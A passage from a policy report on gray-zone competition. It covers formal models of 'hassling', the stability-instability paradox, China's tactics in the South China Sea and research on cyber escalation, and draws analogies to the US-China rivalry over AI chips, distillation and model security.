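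By contrast, *War Without End*, from CEPA, a Washington research institute that works on Europe, argues that Europe has failed to deter Russia's "shadow war" of sabotage and cyberattacks, because Russia expects the gains from many small acts to outweigh the limited punishment each one brings. Part of this disagreement is over what to count. CEPA looks at the damage Russia does, while Gannon and colleagues look at the damage it could do but doesn't. Both can be right, because Russia can fear attacking a NATO country openly and still not fear the penalty for cutting off that country's electricity.

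### Slowing a rival's rise

Gannon and three colleagues model a gray-zone actor that wants to take something. Other gray-zone actors may instead want to stop a rival from growing stronger. Peter Schram, one of the three colleagues, uses the term "hassling" for low-level action that slows a rival's rise without going to war. The standard example is Operation Outside the Box in 2007, when Israel electronically disabled Syria's air defenses and bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building. Israel set back the Syrian program without trying to overthrow the government.

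Schram (2021) argues in *Hassling* that such operations can prevent larger wars. Without hassling, a state that expects a rival to become dangerous, and cannot rely on the rival's promises of restraint, must either accept the danger or fight now. Hassling is a less destructive option because it weakens the rival, which reduces the threat, and spares both sides a full war. *Hassling as Money Burning* adds that if hassling would persist even after a war, it reduces what the winner would gain and so makes a preventive war less tempting.

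But the ability to hassle also affects what the rising state does beforehand. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, a working paper, models this as a game over a prize worth 1:

1. Chance determines whether the rival is good or poor at hassling. The rival knows which, and the rising state knows only the odds.
2. The rising state decides how much to invest in something that would make it stronger, such as a nuclear program.
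3. The rival sees the investment. It can go to war before the investment pays off, hassle to reduce its effect, or accept it.
4. If there is no war, the rival offers the rising state a share of the prize.
5. The rising state accepts the share or fights, with its strength now raised by the investment and lowered by the hassling.

The rival always makes an offer just good enough to avoid a war at the last stage, so the danger of war comes at the third stage. In Schram's basic version, the rising state's only reason to limit its investment is the fear of provoking a war. A rival that hassles well will tolerate more investment before going to war than one that hassles badly, because it can easily undo much of the damage. The rising state must choose between a smaller investment that neither kind of rival would go to war over and a larger one that would provoke a rival that hassles badly into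 war.

In one of Schram's examples, the rising state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today. War would reduce its payoff by 0.4 and the rival's by 0.1, and there is an 80 percent chance that the rival is good at hassling. The rising state can make a cautious investment of 0.625 or a bold one of 0.675. If the rival is good at hassling, the bold investment raises the rising state's payoff only from 0.375 to 0.425. If the rival is poor at it, the bold investment leads to war and cuts the payoff from 0.475 to 0.1. The cautious investment therefore has the higher expected payoff.

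Suppose the rival then gets better at hassling, and both states know it. A good hassler can now undo so much of a cautious investment that the rising state would be left with 0.1, the same as it would get from war. A bold investment, now 0.825, would leave it with 0.275, so the rising state takes the risk of investing boldly. Four times in five the rival hassles, and one time in five there is a war that would not have happened before the rival improved.

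Schram calls this mechanism emboldening. Better hassling can also backfire through predictability. A rival that is good at hassling normally gains when the rising state doesn't know how good it is, because the rising state holds back in case it is facing a poor hassler that would go to war. If public improvements narrow the gap between good and poor hasslers, the rising state is less uncertain and can invest closer to the limit. The table gives the averages implied by Schram's parameters for an example of each mechanism.

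| Example | Rival's hassling ability | Investment | Chance of war | Rising state's average payoff | Rival's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emboldening | Lower | 0.625 | 0% | 0.395 | 0.440 |
| Emboldening | Higher | 0.825 | 20% | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| Predictability | Lower | 0.625 | 0% | 0.350 | 0.463 |
| Predictability | Higher | 0.700 | 0% | 0.325 | 0.438 |

In both examples, both states end up worse off, and the rival would have done better to turn down the improvement even if it had been free. Schram proves that, within the model, these are the only two ways in which better hassling can hurt the state that acquires it. An improvement never backfires if it also makes the rival stronger in an all-out war, or if it stays secret, since the rising state cannot adjust to it. An improvement can also be safe if it makes hassling so easy and thorough that investment is pointless, because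 the rising state might then not invest at all.

Schram's main historical case is Iraq. In 1998, after Iraq had turned away United Nations weapons inspectors, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors, although he had no large weapons program to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American retaliation, and that Iraq could have absorbed another strike like the one in 1998. In a recorded conversation before the war, one of his advisers predicted that the Americans would use air strikes but not send troops. Schram infers that American skill at limited bombing encouraged Saddam to take the risk. Saddam's fear of Iran might explain his behavior by itself, though, and Schram acknowledges that no one can know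 what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at bombing.

Schram's later work is more optimistic about hassling. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, find that the option of limited responses can rule out war and help a rising state show that it means no harm. The results differ because the models assume different kinds of uncertainty. In the 2020 model, the rising state does not know how well its rival can hassle, whereas in Schram and Yoder's model, the rival does not know what the rising state wants. A rising state that limits its own growth then reveals something about its aims. *Hedging for Better Bets* similarly finds that limited containment reduces a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, which makes real cooperation easier to believe. Whether the ability to hassle is dangerous may therefore depend on which uncertainty is greater in a given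 rivalry.

### Nuclear weapons and conflict below them

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder observed that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller conflicts more likely. If neither side can win a nuclear war and both know it, each may feel freer to fight at lower levels. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox and often cite the Cold War as an example, when the superpowers avoided fighting each other directly but armed opposing sides in wars around the world.

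The idea has statistical support. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager compared pairs of nuclear-armed states with one another, whereas earlier studies had compared nuclear with non-nuclear states. A move from an unstable to a stable nuclear balance was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a militarized dispute, a category that ranges from threats of force to open fighting. Few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, however, so the estimate must rest on a small number of rivalries.

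Snyder thought the stability-instability paradox was probably stronger than the opposite effect, in which states avoid small provocations because these could grow, but that it needed heavy qualification. Schram's 2020 paper offers one qualification, that conflict at lower levels also requires states that are good at fighting there. The CIA and KGB had become skilled at covert action, so when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, it could expect Washington to arm rebels and not to put nuclear forces on alert. On this reading, the superpowers' skill at small wars made ambitious moves safer for both.

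Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models conventional wars that can turn nuclear inadvertently. A state that arms itself changes both the balance of power and how long a war would last, which affects the chance of a nuclear accident. Because of that chance, a state may need larger conventional forces to deter an attack. A government that assumes the nuclear balance sets a fixed limit on escalation may therefore run more risk than it intends.

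### Which results survive when the details change

One objection to formal models is that their results come from the rules of the game, whereas real negotiations have no fixed order of moves and states invent the rules as they go. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, address this by using mechanism design to prove results that hold for a whole class of games, whatever the sequence of offers and counteroffers. Many conclusions follow from requiring only that no state gain by imitating the behavior of a stronger or weaker version of itself, and that no state accept a settlement worse than war.

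Earlier researchers had shown that when war and peace are the only outcomes, a defender that is secretly stronger is never less likely to fight. Kenkel and Schram show that this rule can fail once hassling, a conflict short of war, is possible. In one of their examples, a weak defender gets 0.1 from war and 0.05 from hassling, so it fights. A strong defender gets 0.2 from war and 0.3 from hassling, so it hassles. Strength raises the payoff from war, but it raises the payoff from hassling more. Without the option to hassle, both would fight.

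Whether stronger states fight more depends on whether the quality that helps a state in war also helps it in the gray zone. If that quality makes hassling harder or helps it only a little, the old rule holds and stronger states fight more. If it helps hassling more than it helps war, weaker states fight more. Israel's electronic attack on Syria's air defenses is an example of the second case, since the same capability would have been useful in a full-scale war. The first case can arise when a leader expects voters to rally behind a war but not behind sanctions.

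They find that among defenders that avoid war, the one that hassles more always gets the better settlement, because it would not otherwise take on the extra burden. But the same two countries, with the same capabilities, can end up with very different levels of hassling depending on how they negotiate, so no general theory can predict how much hassling a rivalry will involve. In the main results, war occurs only when a state chooses it, so they leave out chance events such as an accidental collision between two ships.

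### What the models imply for AI

These models address armed intervention and nuclear programs, so applying them to the AI rivalry is an inference. Fear of an American invasion does not restrain Chinese companies that copy American models, so the feared response would have to be severe but non-military, such as the United States cutting off all of China's access to American chips and software, or China banning all rare-earth exports. With that change, the two explanations lead to different expectations.

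If fear of punishment restrains Chinese companies, smuggling and disguised distillation should become bolder whenever Washington looks less willing to punish. This has happened several times, including in the year in which the Commerce Department suspended its rule on affiliates of restricted companies. If the companies are just taking the cheapest route, Washington's apparent willingness to punish should make no difference. Smuggling and distillation should instead depend on prices, the supply of chips and how well American developers block suspicious accounts.

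Washington's decision in January 2026 to consider licenses for the H200 chip is a useful case because the two explanations imply opposite effects on smuggling. If smuggling depends on cost, a legal supply of good chips should reduce it, but if it depends on fear, a visible softening should encourage it. China has bought few H200s under license, so the supply effect was probably small, and a marked rise in smuggling during 2026 would be some evidence for the role of fear. Nobody has published figures that could settle the question. Gannon and colleagues had 82 interventions to compare, but smuggled chips and disguised queries are recorded only when someone catches them, and a rise in reported cases may just mean that investigators are looking harder.

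The little evidence available favors the efficiency explanation. The Shanghai researchers who trained a Chinese model on answers from OpenAI's o1 published their method, which people who feared punishment would be unlikely to do. The companies in the American advisory did hide their requests, but they did so to avoid having their accounts blocked, which is an ordinary business risk. That could change if Washington imposed penalties large enough to threaten a company's survival.

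The backfire result may matter more for policy. If American developers and regulators close off distillation, rented computing and smuggled chips together, each route becomes less valuable to China, and alternatives that once looked too risky become relatively attractive. These would probably fall short of war, and might include stealing a model's weights, sabotaging a data center or cutting off minerals. Delafield and colleagues' remedy of first making the worse options unattractive applies here too. For an American company, that means securing its model weights before, or at least while, it shuts out distillers. Blocking distillation is not necessarily a mistake, since in the worked example the same countermeasures succeed if the alternative is poor enough.

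In Schram's model, an improvement in hassling can hurt the state that makes it only if the improvement is public, so a government that could disrupt a rival's AI projects would seem to have reason to keep that ability secret. But a threat the rival doesn't know about can't deter it, and the government would then have to carry out disruption it might have avoided by revealing the ability.

### Are chip controls a form of hassling?

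American chip controls look like hassling because their purpose is to slow a rival. A Lawfare analysis said that one part of the rules aimed to freeze China's ability to manufacture advanced logic chips, and that they were also meant to "degrade" the industry's capacity to progress. Hassling is expected to be costly to the state that does it, and the controls cost American companies sales. Schram's definition is narrower, since it refers to the "limited use of costly and destructive military capital", and a licensing rule destroys nothing. But Schram notes that sanctions work in a similar way, and Kenkel and Schram widen the term to any costly, coercive act short of war. The controls meet the wider definition, although they fit poorly with the gray zone because they are open.

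In Schram's model, the cost of hassling rises faster than its effect, and the history of export controls suggests the same. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The present controls on China are similarly porous, according to the article. Predictability also matters, because when Washington answers each Chinese advance with another published rule, China can push ahead expecting a similar response next time.

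Hassling explains Washington's reversals much less well. A state determined to slow its rival would not let Nvidia sell that rival the H200. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the US government is not racing consistently. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes the loosening as an attempt to keep China dependent on American technology by continuing to supply it. It argues that this will fail because Beijing buys American chips while building up its own industry. Whether or not the policy works, selling chips to create dependence is close to the opposite of hassling. Commercial pressure and the wish for calm relations with Beijing explain the reversals more simply.

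Schram also assumes that hassling can only weaken the rising state. Chip controls may have strengthened China's resolve to make its own chips. If the investment they prompt outweighs the damage they do, the controls strengthen China, but there is no good estimate of the net effect.

The most serious difficulty is that hassling is an alternative to war in all these models. The rising state limits its investment because too much of it would provoke an attack. There is no sign that the United States would have attacked China over AI if it had been unable to restrict chips. Without that threat, nothing in Schram's basic game stops the rising state from investing as much as it can, and the warnings about emboldening and predictability no longer follow. They follow only if some other severe response replaces war, and the model's numbers do not show how severe it would have to be.

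It is also unclear which country is the rising state. In Washington's view, China is catching up and the United States is slowing it down. But from Beijing's perspective, the United States may be about to build AI that would give it a lasting advantage, and China must decide whether to accept that, obstruct it or do something worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a version of this second situation, adapting older signaling games to a state that hopes to avoid a preventive attack by showing that it would not abuse a decisive lead. Schram's model has one riser and one hassler, but in AI each country has reason to think that it is both.

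## How small steps change the status quo: the South China Sea

Much of the evidence about gray-zone competition comes from the South China Sea, where China disputes islands, reefs and waters with the Philippines, Vietnam and others. Since 2012 China has taken control of a shoal, built artificial islands and driven off other countries' boats without starting a war.

### How the tactic works

Raymond Kuo's *Contests of Initiative* (2020) compares five maritime disputes from 2010 to 2014 and finds that China handled them in much the same way, starting with a broad and vague claim. China asserts "historic rights" over about 90 percent of the South China Sea, an area it marks on maps with a nine-dash line, but has never defined exactly what those rights are. After the water cannon incident of December 5, 2026, a Chinese coast guard spokesman claimed jurisdiction over "relevant waters" (China Daily,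 *China Coast Guard takes steps after Philippine vessel disrupts marine survey operations*, 2026). Because the claim has no clear limits, Beijing can treat almost any foreign ship as an intruder and decide later how strictly to enforce it.

China then sends coast guard and maritime militia vessels rather than warships, while its navy stays behind them. The coast guard had five oceangoing patrol ships in 2010 and 60 in 2020. The militia works beside it and is made up mostly of fishermen and other marine workers under the command of the Chinese military. Most militia boats carry no weapons, but at least 84 have water cannons and hulls reinforced for ramming.

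The next step is to outnumber the other side. In May 2014 China moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam claims, and Vietnam sent six ships to stop it. Within a day China had forty vessels around the rig, and it later had as many as 136 government ships there, along with hundreds of fishing boats.

The defender must now accept the change or escalate. Its navy could easily sink coast guard cutters and trawlers, but it would be firing first, at boats that look civilian, with the Chinese navy nearby. Kuo calls China's advantage local escalation dominance, meaning it can defeat a neighbor at each level of force, though it may not be able to defeat the United States. The neighbor's warships therefore matter surprisingly little. In Kuo's statistical analysis of all countries from 1979 to 2001, a target's military strength had little influence on whether another state challenged it. Formal alliances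 deterred challenges most consistently.

If the defender accepts the change, the Chinese ships stay, fishing crews go elsewhere, and other governments see what they could lose by resisting.

Chinese ships do all this under their own flag. Russia hid the identity of its troops in Crimea because it wanted to take land before anyone could react. China wants other countries to follow its rules at sea, and Kuo points out that they can only obey if they know who set the rules.

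### Scarborough Shoal, 2012

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of reef and rocks about 120 nautical miles west of Luzon, the main Philippine island. In April 2012 a Philippine warship found Chinese fishing boats there and tried to arrest the crews. Chinese patrol ships moved between the warship and the fishing boats, and militia boats kept Philippine vessels out of the shoal. Because the Philippines had sent a warship, China could present itself as protecting its fishermen.

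The Philippine ships left in June. Philippine officials believed that Washington had brokered a withdrawal by both sides, but Chinese ships remained, and Beijing denied that it had agreed to leave. Neither side had fired a shot. China's coast guard then turned Filipinos away from their traditional fishing grounds. Manila avoided another confrontation and took its case to an international tribunal, which ruled largely in its favor in 2016, but Beijing rejected the ruling.

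### Island-building, 2013 to 2016

In late 2013 Chinese dredgers began piling sand onto reefs that China already held in the Spratly Islands, in the south of the sea. They created more than 3,200 acres of land. By mid-2016 aircraft had landed on new runways at three of the reefs. One of the three reefs, Mischief Reef, lies within the Philippine exclusive economic zone.

Dredging injures no one, and no single shipload of sand was worth fighting over. US warships began sailing close to the new islands in October 2015, after China had built most of the land. The US used these patrols to assert a right of passage, but they did not stop the building, and by then only an attack on a Chinese base could have undone it.

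Two other claimants, Vietnam and the Philippines, were occupying and enlarging islands in the Spratlys before China arrived, and Vietnam has recently been building on 21 of them. *As South China Sea confrontations ramp up* (Su Mon and Buenaventura, 2026), an analysis for the conflict-monitoring organization ACLED, reports that some observers think Vietnam is closing the gap with China. It also describes new Chinese construction at Antelope Reef, in the Paracel Islands farther north, with room for a runway 2.7 kilometers long. A defender can thus copy the challenger instead of accepting the change or fighting, though this leaves the sea more militarized.

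### Second Thomas Shoal

The Philippines made the first move at Second Thomas Shoal in 1999, when it deliberately ran an old landing ship, the BRP Sierra Madre, aground there and put a small garrison aboard. This was also a fait accompli, since China cannot remove the ship without using force against the garrison. China has instead tried to cut off the garrison's supplies. In March 2014, two Chinese coast guard ships drove away a supply mission, but the Philippines kept the outpost and got later missions through. In October 2023, Chinese ships blocked and collided with two Philippine vessels.

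The most violent clash happened on June 17, 2024, and Manila declined to call it an armed attack. The following month China and the Philippines reached a "provisional arrangement" on resupply, and by August 2026 the Philippines had completed 15 missions without incident, according to *Philippines Says China Blocked Sea Mission, First Since 2024* (Venzon, 2026).

The two governments' accounts of the arrangement contradict each other. Manila says it need not ask permission for resupply missions, does not allow China to inspect its vessels and concedes no sovereignty (Interaksyon, *Philippines says China shoal deal needs no permission for resupply*, 2026). Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that the Philippines must report each mission in advance and that China may block any it has not approved (Fan, *China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai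 Jiao*, 2026; Ren'ai Jiao is the Chinese name for the shoal). The arrangement's vagueness probably helped both governments sign it, and did no harm as long as neither tested the other's interpretation.

The calm ended in 2026. On July 20, Chinese coast guard personnel in a motorboat repeatedly struck a Filipino sailor on the head with a wooden baton, according to the Philippine military (ABC News, *Philippines condemns Chinese coast guard for injuring Filipino sailor*, 2026). Chen (2026) reported in *China lodges protest with Philippines after latest Second Thomas Shoal clash* that China summoned the Philippine ambassador and complained of a "malicious" attack on its own crew. On September 24, Chinese ships stopped a supply mission for the first time since the arrangement began.

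On October 21 supplies got through again. China's coast guard said the delivery was made "with approval from the Chinese side", according to Xinhua's *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026). This does not prove that Manila asked for approval. But if China blocks the missions it has not approved and lets the others pass, then in practice the missions need its permission, whatever the Philippines says.

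### Why there was no war

Part of the reason is the 1951 Mutual Defense Treaty between the United States and the Philippines. Each country promises to "act to meet the common dangers" if the other suffers an armed attack in the Pacific, but neither commits to a particular response.

For decades Washington also left it unclear whether the treaty covered the South China Sea because, Kuo explains, it wanted to deter China without encouraging its allies to start fights. In 1974, when China fought South Vietnam for the Paracels, the United States refused South Vietnam's request for naval help, although the two had fought the Vietnam War together. Washington became more explicit about the Philippines as China grew stronger. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in 2019 that an armed attack on Philippine forces, aircraft or public vessels in the South China Sea would trigger the treaty. The allies'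 2023 guidelines added that this includes attacks on coast guards, a necessary addition because coast guards do most of the confronting. *US warns it will defend Philippines after Chinese vessels incidents* (Gomez, 2023) reports that Washington repeated its warning after the October 2023 collisions. The treaty still does not support any country's claim to the reefs.

The US promise to defend the Philippines has looked less certain in 2026. In August, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, told an audience in Manila that Washington wants "partners, not protectorates". *US Pentagon official's Manila speech exposes alliance fragility* (Global Times, 2026) presented the line as evidence of a weak alliance. *Elbridge Colby's S. China Sea Reassurance Deepens Manila's Trilemma* (Heydarian, 2026) gave the diversion of an aircraft carrier from Asia to the Middle East as another reason for doubt.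 But in May the United States had test-launched a Tomahawk missile from Philippine soil, and Tomahawks can reach mainland China from there. In November the US ambassador called the commitment "ironclad", according to *US reaffirms 'ironclad' defense commitment to Philippines amid China tensions* (Oliquino, 2026).

President Marcos warned that the willful killing of a Filipino would come very close to an act of war. The treaty depends on whether an act counts as an armed attack, whereas Marcos's limit depends mostly on whether someone dies. His limit is easy to understand, but attackers cannot fully control whether they cross it, since a baton blow to the head can kill. The word "willful" could let both governments avoid a conflict by agreeing to call a death an accident, as Philippine officials nearly did with the lost thumb.

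China has its own reasons for restraint. Su Mon and Buenaventura argue that Beijing cares far more about Taiwan than about uninhabited rocks, and does not want a war over the rocks to ruin its patient military buildup. They add that China's armed forces have little combat experience. The Philippines would lose a naval battle with China if it fought alone.

Most encounters in the South China Sea are relatively mild, and the crews appear to know roughly how far to go. Between January 1, 2025, and May 27, 2026, ACLED recorded 56 cases of harassment (such as chasing and blocking), 16 confrontations involving water cannons, boarding or similar acts, and three deliberate collisions.

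The peace has depended partly on luck. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship collided near Scarborough Shoal while chasing a Philippine vessel. If the destroyer had hit the Philippine ship instead, Marcos might have had to decide whether his line applied. *United States-China Gray Zone Conflict in the 2027 to 2032 Battlespace* (Chappell and Angevine, 2023) presents four scenarios in which gray-zone incidents in Asia and Africa grow into armed conflict. Chappell and Angevine designed each one to end that way, so the scenarios show possible routes to war but not how likely war is.

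AI could make such incidents harder to contain. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, list the South China Sea among the places where a smaller conflict could draw in great powers. They argue that the superpowers kept Cold War proxy conflicts from turning into direct war partly because they could communicate directly and their leaders had hours to decide. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions could leave leaders less time, though AI might also improve crisis management. Their estimates rest on judgment because no such conflict has yet tested them.

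### Did deterrence work?

China has used more force against countries without American protection, which supports the view that deterrence held. It fought South Vietnam in 1974, and in 1988 it killed 74 Vietnamese in a clash at Johnson Reef. It has never used comparable force against the Philippines, and the Sierra Madre is still on its shoal after 27 years. Su Mon and Buenaventura write that gray-zone tactics appear to be "a hard limit for Beijing", at least for now, and think the US-Philippine defense treaty plays a significant part in this.

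The comparison with Vietnam is weaker than it looks, because both battles happened before China had a large coast guard that could apply pressure without shooting. Vietnam still has no American guarantee, yet when its ships rammed Chinese ones in 2014, China rammed back and did not open fire. China also removed the oil rig a month earlier than planned, possibly because of Vietnam's resistance. So something besides the treaty must also restrain China.

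The opposing view is that China gained ground anyway. It has held Scarborough Shoal for 14 years and sent an "unprecedented surge" of forces there in 2025, according to CSIS's *Lessons from the Manila Strategy Forum*. The artificial islands remain and make further pressure easier because coast guard and militia ships can resupply there.

Both verdicts fit the deterrence explanation from the formal models, in which a challenger pushes only as far as the defender will tolerate. The treaty seems to set that limit but deter little below it.

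The limit also depends on whether anyone is physically in the way. China gained most where there was no opposing garrison, as at Scarborough Shoal and on the reefs that it already held and then enlarged. It has failed to dislodge the few Filipinos on the Sierra Madre, because it would probably have to kill some of them. The garrison could not win a battle, but its presence means that China could not take Second Thomas Shoal without an unmistakable attack.

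### Comparing the sea with AI

The comparison below is inferred by analogy, because none of these South China Sea studies applies its findings to competition over AI models.

| | South China Sea | AI rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival can see | Ships, runways and injuries, often on video | Data centers, but not what runs inside them |
| Where the threshold lies | An "armed attack" under a treaty, restated many times | No agreed line |
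| What happens to a gain | It stays until someone removes it | It loses value as models improve |
| Who faces whom | A weaker state with a strong ally | Two strong states, with smaller ones between them |
| What is at stake | Less than Taiwan for Beijing; a secondary interest for Washington | Potentially each country's economic and military position |

Salami tactics at sea work partly because they are visible. Fishing crews stop going to Scarborough Shoal because they see the ships waiting there. Secretly training a new AI model cannot change anyone's habits that way. It is more like a fait accompli, because the rival is surprised when it finds out. The rival also has fewer mild ways to respond. A coast guard can move from a radio warning to blocking a ship's path and then to a water cannon, and its opponent sees each step coming. A government that only suspects a hidden training run has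 nothing to block, so it may do nothing until its fears justify something drastic.

Some small steps in AI are visible too. Mass distillation resembles fishing in disputed waters, because companies do it repeatedly and each unpunished round makes it look more normal. The lesson that small violations become a habit therefore applies to AI. Evidence is harder to share in AI, though. Filipino sailors filmed the baton attack, and Manila regularly takes journalists to disputed waters, but the records of suspicious queries belong to American AI companies, which have commercial reasons not to publish them.

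Seventy-five years of the treaty alliance and increasingly clear statements seem to have deterred the worst acts, but they have not stopped the ramming. If Washington and Beijing each announced which attacks on data centers they would answer with force, they might similarly prevent the most dangerous sabotage. The announcements would do little about smuggling or copying, and might even imply that these are tolerable. Without such announcements, each side has to guess the other's limit, and may stop well short of it or cross it unknowingly.

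The AI rivalry has no good equivalent of the Sierra Madre. The fear of killing someone aboard the ship protects the shoal, but a hacker can copy a model's weights without putting anyone's life at risk. Developers can still lock the weights behind strong security, which forces a thief to break in and removes the excuse of ordinary use.

Early resistance matters more against island building than against distillation, because artificial islands last and copied models soon become outdated. In AI, it matters most for the parts of the industry that last, such as chip factories and the skills of the people who run them. A Chinese chip industry able to match Nvidia would resemble an artificial island much more than any single model does.

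In the AI rivalry, Kuo's finding about alliances applies mainly to third countries. In the South China Sea, China exploits the fact that the shoals are vital to the Philippines but not to the United States. The chip controls have a similar weakness. The United States needs Malaysia, Singapore and others to keep advanced chips from reaching China, and those countries care less about the AI race than about the data centers they hope to host. China could exploit that difference without confronting the United States.

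The reassuring lesson of the South China Sea, that two nuclear powers can press against each other for years without fighting, is the one least likely to apply to AI. Both countries have been patient there because they had more important interests to protect. If leaders in either capital came to believe that AI would decide which country dominates the other, they would have no larger interest to restrain them.

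## How cyber operations stay below the threshold of war

A treaty and a garrison have helped prevent war at Second Thomas Shoal. Cyber operations, in which hackers spy on or disrupt a rival's computer networks, face no such obstacles, and governments have not agreed which intrusions would count as an armed attack. Yet no state has gone to war over a cyber operation. Scholars disagree about why, and the disagreement matters for AI because one explanation depends on how hard hacking is, and AI is making hacking easier.

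### Why states hold back

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett call their explanation cyber persistence theory. Borders keep armies apart most of the time, but computer networks keep rivals in constant contact. A government has to assume that someone is always trying to get into its systems. It also has good reason to keep trying to get into its rivals' systems, because stolen designs and other small gains can add up to a shift in national power. Because states can gain so much this way, they have little reason to start a war.

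Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, argue that states have settled on limits to cyber competition without negotiating them. States conduct cyber operations against each other but avoid those whose effects would equal an armed attack's. The idea comes from Herman Kahn, a Cold War nuclear strategist, who observed that enemies in a limited war can learn from each other's reactions which moves count as escalation. States can accept a limit and still oppose what happens below it. An essay in Lawfare gives the example of North Korea, which steals currency online to get around sanctions. The United States tries to stop the thefts, but both countries seem to have avoided tampering with the integrity of a currency, which could undermine the global financial system.

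The theory supports persistent engagement, a policy in which US Cyber Command keeps contesting its adversaries' operations, often inside their own networks. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect this to make the limits clearer. Critics in Lawfare accept that disrupting adversaries may make sense but doubt that it leads to stability.

Fischerkeller and Harknett also name three ways the limits could fail. States have not yet worked out which acts below the limit are acceptable, so some may try to make very disruptive ones seem normal. A state may misjudge what its rival will tolerate. And a state that keeps losing may be tempted to launch a preventive attack.

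They separate all this from the gray zone, but mostly because they define the gray zone very broadly, as extending up to declared war. Their definition includes the American occupation of the Dominican Republic in 1965 and 1966, which involved more than 40,000 troops and which Mazarr's definition would exclude. Their more useful point is that ships and soldiers meet only occasionally, and each meeting can become a crisis, whereas hackers are always present. The tactics still overlap. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the fait accompli describes most states' behavior in cyberspace better than threats and bargaining do, though imperfectly.

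Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, offer a simpler explanation, that cyber weapons are not much good for escalating. They give four reasons:

- **The weapon may not exist when a leader wants it.** A bomb works on a hangar or a factory, but hackers must build many cyber weapons for one particular system and first find a way in. The Stuxnet code that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges targeted a specific model of Siemens controller. Access also disappears when the defender updates its software. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months.
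- **The damage is usually limited.** In 2015, hackers whom investigators linked to Russia cut off electricity to 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but only for several hours. Hurricane Sandy left 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, some of them for weeks, and the outages caused about 50 deaths. A conventional attack of even modest size can kill far more people.
- **Using a weapon has a price.** An attack reveals the method, so the attacker usually loses both the weapon and whatever it was learning by spying on the target.
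- **Few leaders will answer hacking with bombs.** Borghard and Lonergan find only two cases in which states did so, an American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither target was a state.

These difficulties also slow a crisis. After each exchange, both sides need time to find new ways into each other's systems, and leaders can use the pause to calm tempers and talk. States can prepare by gaining access to a rival's systems years in advance. Borghard and Lonergan accept this but argue that the rival may discover the access before a crisis, and that the attacker would struggle to replace it once the exchange had begun.

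States may keep cyber operations below the threshold of war because quiet competition serves them better than war, or because their tools are slow and unreliable. Both explanations predict the same behavior today. If hacking becomes easier, little should change under the first explanation, but under the second, states would lose some of their reason for restraint.

Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations have worked as a pressure-release valve in the relatively peaceful period since the Cold War, because they give leaders a nonlethal way to respond. But this may not always hold, since conditions between states can change quickly and the same operations could then set off a conflict.

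### What the incident records show

Erica Lonergan, formerly Borghard, told the Atlantic Council that researchers had found little evidence that cyber operations cause escalation, and that the consensus had begun to shift as a result. For years, most officials and scholars had assumed that such operations were dangerously escalatory.

Much of that evidence comes from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and colleagues compile. It covers only pairs of rival states. Researchers search public sources, classify each operation and check one another's coding. In the current version, a news report and a technical report support each entry. The researchers rate severity from one (simple probing) to ten (mass death caused directly by an attack).

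Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen analyzed 272 cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 for the Cato Institute. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Responses were usually no more severe than the original attack. Of the 35 stronger responses, 25 were American operations against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. In an earlier count for the Council on Foreign Relations, 78 percent of cyber actions drew no counterstrike, and only two cyber responses were more severe than the original action.

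The second version of the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID) extends to 2020. It has 433 incidents according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, but 429 according to Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023) in *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)*. Espionage makes up 61 percent of incidents, and attacks that degrade or destroy systems make up 10.7 percent. Few incidents reach severity level five or six, and none goes higher. Only 2.8 percent win a political concession.

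These figures show that governments seldom answer a publicly known intrusion with something worse, but not why, since both explanations predict that pattern. The figures also leave out unreported operations, which Valeriano and Jensen concede are countless, and governments have the most reason to hide their boldest retaliation. The count also depends heavily on definitions. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which is not limited to rival states, lists 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) argues that researchers often use the number or severity of incidents as a stand-in for escalation, which makes studies hard to compare.

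The war in Ukraine is a harder test, because Russia was already at war with Ukraine and had little reason to fear starting one. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* finds that cyberattacks increased but that Russia never launched an all-out cyberwar on Ukraine or its Western backers. That fits Borghard and Lonergan's view better than the idea of tacit limits. Russia was already firing missiles at power stations, so it had no need to refrain from hacking them, and the likelier reason for its restraint is that missiles work better.

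### What people say they would do

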